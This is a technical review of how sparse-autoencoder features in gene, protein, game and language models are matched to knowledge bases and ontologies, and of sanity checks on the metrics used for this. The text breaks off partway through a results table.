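Suppose gene T makes a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes, and this one switches on genes A and B. In ordinary cells, the activity of all three genes rises and falls together, so a model can predict B's activity well from A's when B is hidden. But silencing A doesn't change B's activity, whereas silencing T lowers the activity of both A and B. A model could therefore predict the activity of hidden genes well without any information about which gene controls which.

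| Claim | Evidence needed in this example |
|---|---|
| A feature matches a recorded concept | Its strongest genes overlap with the recorded targets of T |
| The model uses the feature | Switching the feature off changes the model's predictions for A and B |
| The model has learned the causal relation | Given a normal cell, it predicts that silencing T lowers A and B, and that silencing A leaves B alone |

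A feature can match a gene set without affecting later layers. It can also be important to the model's predictions because A and B tend to occur together, even if nothing in the model distinguishes T from its targets. Kendiukhov later called the last two rows of the table "model-internal" and "biological" causality.

### Switching features off

To test whether Geneformer uses its annotated features, Kendiukhov took 50 heavily annotated features from layer 11, set each to zero in 200 cells and ran the remaining layers. Kendiukhov then calculated the ratio of the average absolute change in the model's output at genes covered by the feature's annotation to the average absolute change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features.

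In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the experiment giving every gene the same activity value, 1.0, because the measured values had not been saved. This is plausible because activity values are a large part of scGPT's normal input, but only a repeat with real values could confirm it, and until then the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

The highest ratios for Geneformer don't belong to the features with the largest effects:

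| Annotation | Change at annotated genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Mitotic spindle microtubules | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| Mitotic spindle microtubules | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The ratio of 114.5 is mostly due to a tiny denominator, which could result from increases and decreases at other genes cancelling out. The two features for the mitotic spindle, which separates chromosomes when a cell divides, have the same annotation, but removing one raises the output for the annotated genes and removing the other lowers it. The enrichment test doesn't distinguish between them.

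The test also has some built-in bias toward annotated genes. Removing a feature directly changes the calculation only at genes where the feature is active, and its label comes from the genes where it is most active. A fairer test would also remove other equally active features and compare the effects on the same genes.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test on two small language models. A program labelled each SAE feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. This enrichment test rejected all 16 artificial features, such as random directions. Yet among 405 strongly enriched real features, removing the feature harmed predictions of its labelled token significantly more than other predictions in only 45 percent of cases. For equally active features with different labels, the figure was 0.5 percent. Enrichment is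 therefore informative about use, but for more than half of the enriched features, the results did not support the assumption that the feature affects its labelled token.

The removal test could account for part of the shortfall. On the smaller model, it detected 90 percent of directions built to influence a given token but only 40 percent of the enriched features, so its lack of sensitivity probably explains only a little of the shortfall. But switching features on where they were normally inactive supported 65 percent of the enriched features, so a feature that fails one causal test may still pass another.

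Features without an annotation can still be important. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer one at a time and counted how many features in three later layers changed. Of the 20 features with the most effects, 8 had no annotation. Kendiukhov calls this striking, but 46 percent of all the features tested had none, so annotation and influence seem unrelated. The fifth most influential feature is labeled "Herpes simplex infection", although the cells came from an experiment unrelated to herpes.

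Selecting well-annotated features can also make a network look more orderly than it is. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched off 120 such features in Geneformer and found that 52.4 percent of the annotated features they affected shared a database term with them. When 20 features were instead drawn at random from the annotated pool, the share was 21.5 percent in one draw and 26.3 percent in another. Both shares were still at least 2.5 times the rate after shuffling the terms among features.

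### Silencing genes in living cells

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) silences a chosen gene in living cells. Kendiukhov used published measurements of K562 cells in which other researchers had silenced one gene at a time. The test covered 100 silenced genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets in the database TRRUST, and used 20 cells per gene. Kendiukhov ran the measurements through Geneformer and compared the layer-11 features with those of untreated cells.

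In 92 of the 100 cases, at least one feature changed. For the transcription factors, Kendiukhov then tested whether the strongest genes of the changed features were enriched for the factor's known targets. This was true for only 3 of 48 factors, which is no better than chance. If each factor had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, 2.4 would pass on average, and three or more would pass 43 percent of the time.

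The dictionary had learned only from K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells. With the new dictionary, 5 of 48 factors passed, but none of the original three did, as one would expect if most of the successes were accidents.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE or its training data. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory relations, 20 cells give a noisy measurement, and a list of 20 genes may contain few of a factor's targets. One could check whether these limits matter by running the same enrichment test on the genes whose measured activity changed after each silencing. If the known targets were rarely enriched among those genes either, the test could not have found them in Geneformer's features.

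A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because Geneformer received the cells after the silencing, when the activity of the targets had already changed. A feature for those targets could respond to the altered input even if the model had learned nothing about the factor that controls them. A more informative test would give the model a normal cell, remove the factor from the input and compare the predicted changes with the measured ones.

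In the circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov predicted that if switching off feature 1 lowered feature 2, silencing the main genes of feature 1 would lower the expression of the main genes of feature 2. The preprint (Kendiukhov, 2026) reported that the predicted direction was right for 56.4 percent of gene pairs, against 50 percent for guessing. But about 85 percent of the predictions were decreases, as were 53 to 59 percent of the measured changes, so some of the predictions would match by chance. If 56 percent of the changes are decreases, predictions unrelated to them would be right 0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44 = 54 percent of the time. After correcting for this, the published version found an advantage over chance of 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and 0.35 points in another cell line.

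The pairs of transcription factors and target genes predicted from the features appeared 1.12 times as often as expected by chance in TRRUST, and 2.06 times as often in data on where transcription factors bind to DNA. The choice of database therefore affects how much regulatory information a model appears to contain. But binding is a loose standard, because it links a factor to more than a third of all possible genes in these data, and a factor can bind near a gene without controlling it.

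Kendiukhov had also looked for regulation in Geneformer's attention weights, which determine how much the calculation for one gene draws on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that these weights ranked a gene that responded to another gene's silencing above one that didn't about 70 percent of the time, the same as simple correlations between genes. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell was right 88 percent of the time, even though that ranking is the same whichever gene a biologist silences. Adding the attention weights to such simple statistics didn't improve the predictions.

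Some regulatory information may still be present in a form that these tests miss. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports a gene-regulatory signal in gene representations averaged over many cells. Averaging discards the differences between cells, so a search for features that respond to the silencing of a particular gene could miss this signal.

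## Language models: board games, known tasks and graphs built from features

General text is the hardest case for match scores because words, unlike proteins and genes, usually have no identifier that links them to a database record. "Washington" can refer to a president, a state, a city or a government, and "because" refers to nothing that a knowledge graph would list. In 2024, two groups avoided the problem by choosing settings where a program can work out every relevant fact. More recent studies match features to classes in public ontologies, and one builds a knowledge graph from the features themselves.

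### Linking text to entities

Entity linkers are programs that use context to decide which entry in a knowledge base a word refers to, but they can only choose from the entries they have. In *EDIN* (2022), a benchmark for entities missing from a knowledge base, a linker that lacks those entities scores 0 on them by every metric. Each wrong link would attach the wrong facts to an input and make a good feature look inaccurate in a match score.

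Even when entities are linked to the correct DBpedia records, some records are more complete than others. According to *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026), popular entities have more triples, and people are more likely to have checked them. This could produce false definitions for features like those in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which separate entities that Google's Gemma 2 recognises from ones it doesn't. No knowledge graph records which entities Gemma 2 recognises. But d'Aquin and Klochko's method fills in missing values with 0, so a decision tree could still separate the two groups by any property that DBpedia records mostly for famous entities. The resulting definition might be "has a recorded employer", even though the feature has nothing to do with employment.

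Many concepts of interest, such as tone, intent and deception, are not properties of entities. A sarcastic remark and a sincere one can mention the same people and places, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Researchers can list such concepts separately, but no list is complete. In a study of the geometry of SAE features, Zhang and colleagues found that 89 percent of the features they studied matched no letter, prefix or spelling form on their list.

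### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models trained on game records, one for chess and one for Othello. The chess model receives a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts the next one. It never receives the board, but the moves determine the position, so a program can check at any point whether there is a knight on f3. Chess has 768 properties of this kind (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128 (64 squares times two colours). For chess, the team also listed strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it.

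The models had clearly learned something about the board. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. Coverage finds the feature that best detects each property and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{f,\,t}\;F_1(f_t,\, g)$$

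Here *G* is the set of properties, and *f_t* is feature *f*, counted as active when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum. The program tries ten values of *t*, from 0 to 0.9.

Board reconstruction measures how well the features together predict the state of the board. A program first uses 1,000 games to find the properties that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95, meaning that the property holds in at least 95 percent of the board positions that activate the feature. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever at least one feature that detects it is active. The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, averaged over board positions. The table gives the best results for piece locations.

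| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage when several features share a property. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 400 positions, and four features are each active on a different 100 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 for this property is 0.40. Reconstruction combines the four features with OR and predicts the knight correctly in every position. Features for common arrangements of pieces would behave like this if each arrangement included the knight but the knight also appeared in others.

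The random control is especially useful for coverage, where random weights score 0.27 in Othello and 0.11 in chess. A chess board has at most 32 pieces, so no more than 4 percent of the chess properties can hold at once, compared with up to half of the Othello properties. A feature that is active for unrelated reasons will therefore coincide with an Othello property more often, which probably explains the difference. The 0.52 for Othello is less impressive given that random weights score 0.27. For reconstruction, the random scores are close to zero, so nearly all of the 0.85 and 0.95 depends on what the models learned.

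Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on older measures such as reconstruction error. They take this as a sign that their scores detect real improvements. They may be right, but coverage uses only the best feature for each property, so having more features to choose from could also raise the score by chance. Scoring random models at both sizes would show how much of the gain this explains.

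The choice of properties matters even in chess. The features mostly tracked the board from the point of view of the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". If the team had scored them on all positions using a list written in terms of white and black, many would have looked poor. The team avoided this by using only positions in which white was about to move. Researchers still study board-game models, for instance in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which concerns rule violations in Othello, but nobody can compute the equivalent of a board for ordinary prose.

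### A task with known attributes

Prose allows a similar test if the task is narrow enough. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and what information they use: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which comes first.

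Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary from these three attributes. For each value, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation list *a* is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{single = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

To change Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's. They then compared the model's next word with the word it predicted when they instead inserted the real activations from a sentence about Anna. The two words matched in more than 80 percent of cases for every attribute. The three attributes therefore describe these activations well, and a good SAE could in principle have a feature for each value.

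For each SAE feature, a program then found the yes-or-no property with the highest F1. The candidate properties included single names, a name in a given position, groups of up to ten names (30 for SAEs trained on web text) and the gender usually associated with a name. Many features scored high, both in SAEs trained on the task's own sentences and in those trained on ordinary web text.

To test these labels, the team removed the features that best matched the old value and added those that best matched the new one, changing up to six features. With the SAEs trained on the task, this worked nearly as well as a search that ignored the labels and picked whichever features brought the activations closest to the target. This is evidence that the labels identify the right features. But neither method gave much control. Both could change the order of the names but could change the single name only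 slightly. The dictionary built from the attributes needed just one feature removed and one added.

The SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions fixed at random values. A feature can therefore match a relevant property closely and still give poor control over it. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might give more control.

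They also found a reason why an SAE may have no feature matching a concept that the network represents and uses. In one part of the model, the single name and the repeated name both affect the output, but the SAEs had many features for single names and few for repeated ones. The vectors for single names were slightly longer there, and when the team shortened them, features for repeated names began to appear. They call this occlusion, in which an SAE tends to learn features for whichever concept contributes more to the activations.

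### Places, species and Wikidata classes

Names of places and species are easier to link to recorded knowledge than most words, and public resources already classify them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and measured how well these recovered the categories in three hierarchies, which covered prefixes, places and species. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest SAE sizes recovered the categories best.

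Peng and colleagues' results bear on feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had found to be more common in larger dictionaries. In some cases, recovery of a general category fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again at still larger sizes. Peng and colleagues predicted this from a theory in which a network has a fixed set of basic features and a growing dictionary recovers more of them, starting with the most common. Consistent with this theory, about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features reappeared in every larger dictionary they trained. The later rise could be partly because larger dictionaries offer more features to choose from, but that alone can't explain why recovery fell first.

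Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tested whether features for a class affect a model's answers. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Their benchmark draws on Wikidata (a public knowledge graph), WordNet and schema.org (a vocabulary for describing web pages). It has 1,099 entities from 54 classes, plus 1,113 concepts for questions about whether one concept is a kind of another.

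Suppose the model answers "city" when the prompt asks what Amsterdam is an instance of. The researchers replace the values of selected features with those the model produces for Australia, which should change the answer to "country". With the same replacement, the model should still answer "the Netherlands" when the prompt asks which country Amsterdam belongs to. The final score averages the success rates on both kinds of question. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because it fails every question of the first kind and passes every one of the second. Copying the entire activation list could score about the same by passing the first kind and failing the second, so only scores well above 0.5 suggest that a method has isolated the class.

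For the SAE, Zhang and colleagues chose the features from which a simple classifier could best predict the class, but the best results came from methods trained on such replacements to find a group of directions. Even those methods changed some of the other answers, and success varied considerably between classes. The models use information about ontology classes, but none of the methods separated it cleanly from other information about the entity.

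Another option is to train features to fit the ontology, as Liu and colleagues did for proteins. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserved one feature for each of six relations, such as birth city, in a GPT-2 model trained on invented biographies. Replacing one reserved feature with another changed which fact the model gave in 94.8 percent of cases. In a standard SAE, the feature most informative about a relation was no more informative than the next one. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between features and relations comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

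### Matching ontologies across languages

Features can also help match one ontology to another. If two ontologies both have a class for authors, descriptions of the two classes should activate similar features. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) tried this with 16 ontologies about conferences, for which experts had recorded 174 pairs of matching classes.

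They turned each class into a short English text, translated it into French and Chinese by machine, and ran all versions through Gemma 2. They kept only the features that were active in both English and the other language, and averaged their activations. The aim was to remove features for grammar and vocabulary and keep those for meaning. They then measured how well the similarity between two classes predicted whether the experts had matched them:

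| Description of the class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

These correlations are modest, but adding a second language raised all of them. The remaining features are harder to explain. For one "Author" class, the three features that remained in English and Chinese have published labels that refer to the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". O'Reilly and colleagues accept that such labels don't look related to the concept, but still suggest that averaging leaves a purer form of its meaning. Comparing these results with those from two English paraphrases would show whether translation is necessary or whether any rewording removes enough noise.

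A later method suggests another explanation for the odd labels. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* that, without any correction, features active on more than 1 percent of tokens accounted for 56 to 91 percent of the similarity between correctly matched items. One feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99 percent of tokens. Keeping only features shared between languages doesn't remove such a feature, because it is active in every language.

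Their method, SAE-IDF, instead multiplies each feature's activation by a weight that depends on how rare the feature is:

$$\mathrm{weight} = \log\frac{N}{1 + n}$$

*N* is the number of items, and *n* is the number of items on which the feature is active. Negative weights become zero. With 1,000 items, a feature active on 999 of them has a weight of 0, and a feature active on nine has a weight of 4.6.

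The table gives results for Gemma 2 on three tasks: matching classes between the knowledge graphs NELL and DBpedia (129 pairs), between YAGO and Wikidata (304 pairs), and between Chinese and English terms from different conference ontologies. Each score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a score of 1 means the correct answer always comes first.

| Compared by | NELL to DBpedia | YAGO to Wikidata | Chinese to English |
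|---|---|---|---|
| the text itself | 0.936 | 0.899 | 0.230 |
| raw activations | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| random dictionary, weighted | 0.901 | 0.797 | 0.533 |
| SAE features, unweighted | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.404 |
| SAE features, weighted | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.754 |

The knowledge-graph scores are very high, but classes in these graphs often have similar names, and even a random dictionary reaches 0.90 on the first task. The Chinese terms are a better test because the text gives few clues. The learned features clearly beat random ones there, but they aren't essential, since subtracting the average and the most widely shared direction from the raw activations gives 0.760, slightly more than SAE-IDF.

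The advantage of SAE features is that one can see which of them produce a match. When the method matches NELL's "trainstation" to DBpedia's "RailwayStation", two features for railways and stations account for 93 percent of the similarity. Some errors are just as easy to trace. For example, the method matches the Chinese term for "has first name" to "has name" because both strongly activate a feature labelled "variable names in programming code". But the calculation doesn't use these labels, so successful matching is evidence for the features but not for their labels.

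### A knowledge graph made of features

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, build a new graph with features as its nodes, whereas d'Aquin and Klochko look up features in an existing graph. Their case study uses a biology textbook and SAEs with about 65,000 features for each of two neighbouring layers of a Gemma 2 model.

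Most active features have little to do with biology, so the team first removes those that respond to punctuation, formatting or general textbook language. A program compares each feature's activity in the biology book with its activity in a history book and a geology book, and shortlists 30,000 features that are unusually active in the biology book or concentrated in particular parts of it. An automated judge then checks example sentences to determine whether each feature stands for a visible, distinctive biological concept.

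The remaining features form two graphs. The co-occurrence graph links features that tend to be active in the same sentences. The strength of a link is the IoU between the sets of sentences that activate the two features. The team repeats the calculation for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters.

The mechanism graph links a feature in one layer to features in the next for a particular sentence. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the step from one layer to the next. The strength of the link from feature *a* to feature *b* is

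$$F_{ab} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k}\; g_{i,a}\; A_{ak}^{+}\; t_{i,k}\; G_{bk}^{+}\; g_{i,b}$$

For each token *i* and transcoder unit *k*, *t* is the unit's activation, and each *g* is 1 if its feature is active and 0 otherwise. *A* measures how strongly feature *a* tends to activate the unit, and *G* how strongly the unit's output raises feature *b*. The plus signs set negative values to zero, so the graph can't show one feature suppressing another. A link requires all five factors to be positive on the same token. This is more specific than co-occurrence, but *b* might have been active without *a*, so Winnicki and colleagues don't claim that the links are the model's unique causal structure.

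In the case study, the co-occurrence graph largely followed the textbook's organisation. Features for inheritance, biotechnology, hormones and breathing were active in different regions, and the subchapters on breathing overlapped within one region. Links between features associated with the same chapter made up 87 percent of the total link strength in the sentence-level graph, compared with 23 percent in the chapter-level graph.

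It is hard to judge how impressive the 87 percent is, because the filter favours features concentrated in particular parts of the book, and many of those would share a chapter with their neighbours anyway. A graph of the textbook's own words would probably show a similar pattern, since words like "trachea" and "lung" appear together in the chapter on breathing. Winnicki and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a graph. The result shows that the selected features follow the book's topics, but it doesn't establish that each feature's label is accurate.

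### Labels written by a language model

An automated labelling step turns the two graphs into knowledge graphs by adding a short phrase to each link. Winnicki and colleagues compare this step to using language models to describe individual features. To label a co-occurrence link, the step uses sentences in which both features are active and others in which only one is. A second check rejects phrases that are too general or just repeat the features' descriptions.

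In one example, a link joins a feature described as "yellow" to another for national parks. The sentences that activate both are mostly about Yellowstone, so the link's label should refer to a place name, not a colour. These sentences help the program write a sensible label. But the label would be just as sensible if the first feature responded only to "Yellowstone" and never to the colour. The description "yellow" would then be wrong, even though the graph would still be readable.

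DBpedia takes a painter's birthplace from Wikipedia, whose editors recorded it without seeing any activations, so the record can contradict a feature's proposed meaning. The labels in Winnicki and colleagues' graph come from the same activations they are supposed to explain, so if the evidence changes, the program can write a new label to fit it. Auto-interpretability scores avoid part of this problem by testing a description on new passages, but judging that a graph looks coherent doesn't test its labels on new data.

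A language model's approval of a concept is a poor substitute for testing the concept on held-out data. In the study of spelling features, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check whether a proposed concept captured what two features had in common. Of the concepts that did well on held-out data, 38 percent passed this check, compared with 37 percent of the others. Public descriptions may also lack the evidence needed to check them. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four highest-ranked features in Neuronpedia, a public database of features and their descriptions. Three had no recorded activations, and one of those had no description either.

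An existing ontology could provide the missing check. One could turn the labelled links into triples, such as (alveolus, part of, lung), and count how many appear in an anatomy ontology that the labelling program never used. Pairing the same features at random would show how many triples would match by chance. A triple missing from the ontology could still be true, but one that contradicts it would suggest that a feature or link is mislabelled.

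## Testing the scores: altered labels, random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can test a score by damaging something it should depend on and checking whether the score falls. One team altered the concept labels, another replaced a network's weights with random numbers, and a third fixed parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at random values. Several widely used scores barely changed in these tests.

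### Removing and adding labels

A metric should give the correct concept a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests of this. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half, to simulate a concept that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, to simulate a concept that is too broad.

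They applied both tests to 18 metrics, using units from image and language models. A metric passed if altering the labels lowered the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. It also had to pass on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

The table combines a worked example, which isn't from the paper, with the team's results on real units. In the example, a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the original labels match it exactly, so every metric starts at 1.

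| Metric | Example: half the labels removed | Example: labels doubled | Real units whose score fell: half removed | Real units whose score fell: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
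| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |

Only the first five passed. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on active inputs and accuracy on silent ones. AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random silent one, with ties counting as half. With yes-or-no labels, the two measures are equal.

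Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. In the example, doubling the labels creates 10 errors among the 9,990 inputs where the feature is silent, so accuracy on those inputs hardly changes. F1 and IoU avoid this problem because they leave out inputs where the feature is silent and the concept is absent. Correlation includes those inputs but corrects for the agreement expected by chance when both the feature and the concept are rare. In the team's simulations, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test when the concept was present in more than 10 percent of inputs.

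Sampling can turn a good metric into a bad one. Some auto-interpretability studies, including those by Bills and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, calculate correlation on a mixture of the strongest inputs and random ones. Correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs of each kind. If a concept is present in 0.1 percent of inputs, doubling its labels adds the label to another 0.1 percent. A random sample of 25 inputs will miss all of these additions about 97.5 percent of the time, so it usually contains no evidence that the concept is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very well on such samples.

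The results were almost the same when the team used real broader categories instead of random extra labels. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67.

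Balanced accuracy scored 0.80 in that comparison, almost as much as F1, even though it had failed the extra labels test. This is probably because most of the wrong concepts were unrelated to the neuron. A metric can reliably reject unrelated concepts but fail to reject one that is slightly too broad.

### The decision-tree score

Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test decision trees, but their results suggest a weakness in d'Aquin and Klochko's score. The score is the accuracy on 20 high and 20 low inputs, which is a balanced accuracy that leaves out the inputs in between. It should therefore pass the missing labels test and fail the extra labels test when the concept is rare. This is an inference from how the score works, not a published result.

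Suppose a feature responds to exactly the 200 materials, out of 70,000, that have a certain property. The 20 materials with the highest responses all have it and the 20 with the lowest don't, so the score is 100 percent. Deleting half of the labels lowers the score to about 75 percent. But if a program adds the label to 200 other materials at random, there is a 94 percent chance that none of the 20 lowest receives it and the score stays at 100 percent. For a property shared by a quarter of all materials, doubling the labels in this way would lower the score to about 83 percent.

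The tree may therefore use a definition that is too broad. If a feature responds to painters born in Florence and none of the 20 painters with the lowest activations is Italian, "born in Florence" and "born in Italy" both classify all 40 painters correctly, so the tree could use either.

One could fix this by applying the tree's definition to the whole dataset and calculating its F1 score or its correlation with the feature's activations. If the dataset had 300 painters from Florence and 3,000 from Italy as a whole, "born in Florence" would have an F1 of 1 and "born in Italy" an F1 of 0.18.

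### Networks with random weights

A high score for the right label can also be no evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them.

They made three kinds of copy. The first replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The second kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training began. As a further control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

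A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the yes-or-no test on highlighted tokens. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC was about the same for the trained model and all three kinds of random copy. Only the noise control was close to chance. In the smaller models, the trained version scored higher by a clearer margin.

The features themselves were not the same. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. For each token *t*, they calculated its share *p_t* of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples, and then the entropy of these shares:

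$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that responds only to the word "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

| Version of the model | Fuzzing score (6.9 billion parameters) | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| trained | high | rises from layer to layer |
| random weights | about as high | usually lower, with no rise |
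| trained, with noise as input | near chance | high in every layer |

Entropy separates trained from random models here, but it doesn't measure quality, since meaningless features also have high entropy. A feature with high entropy and a good description is more likely to represent something the network learned.

A random network can produce such easily described features because it doesn't destroy the differences between tokens. The word "file" enters with the same embedding each time, and the random weights process it in the same way. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer. If the input *x* is a sparse combination *z* of directions in a matrix *D*, multiplying by random weights *W* gives

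$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The output is still a sparse combination, with the same *z* and new directions *WD*. An SAE can find those directions even if the network was never trained. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs more sparse, but the team leaves open which effect matters more in Pythia.

Other researchers were less surprised. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because single-token features are easy to describe, and adds that all the paper's examples from random models are of this kind. The commenter quotes an experiment by Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. The SAE had many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but the team couldn't make sense of most others.

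Even with this explanation, a researcher who sees only the average score can't tell whether it comes from single-token features. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score isn't evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random networks, not that SAEs find nothing more.

Knowledge-base scores have been better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues' chess scores fell sharply when the network had random weights, and Simon and Zou found no Swiss-Prot matches in a protein model with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data, because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare in the way words are.

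A simpler reason may be that whether a knight is on f3 depends on the whole game so far, so a feature for a single token can't match it well. A knowledge-base score should then be able to detect learning when the recorded concept can't be read off a single token. It should be poor at detecting learning when the concept can be read that way, as may be true of the element properties that matched MEGNet's features.

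The metric could also have hidden a difference. Heap and colleagues used AUC, which failed the extra labels test, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used F1. Rescoring the Pythia features with F1, on text where active tokens are as rare as usual, would show how much the choice of metric matters.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

The SAE itself can be the source of a misleading score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs on trained language models with SAEs that could learn only in part:

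- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, each feature's activation depends on a fixed random direction. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

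According to the abstract, these baselines "match" full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

Interpretability here is a detection score, the language model's accuracy in telling 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 that don't. Sparse probing is similar to a match score. For each labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, a program selects the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the label, then trains a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing would be right half the time.

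Causal editing works like the earlier test with Amsterdam and Australia. The researchers move feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. As in that test, an edit with no effect scores about 0.5.

The best figures come from different variants. The next table gives the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

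| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
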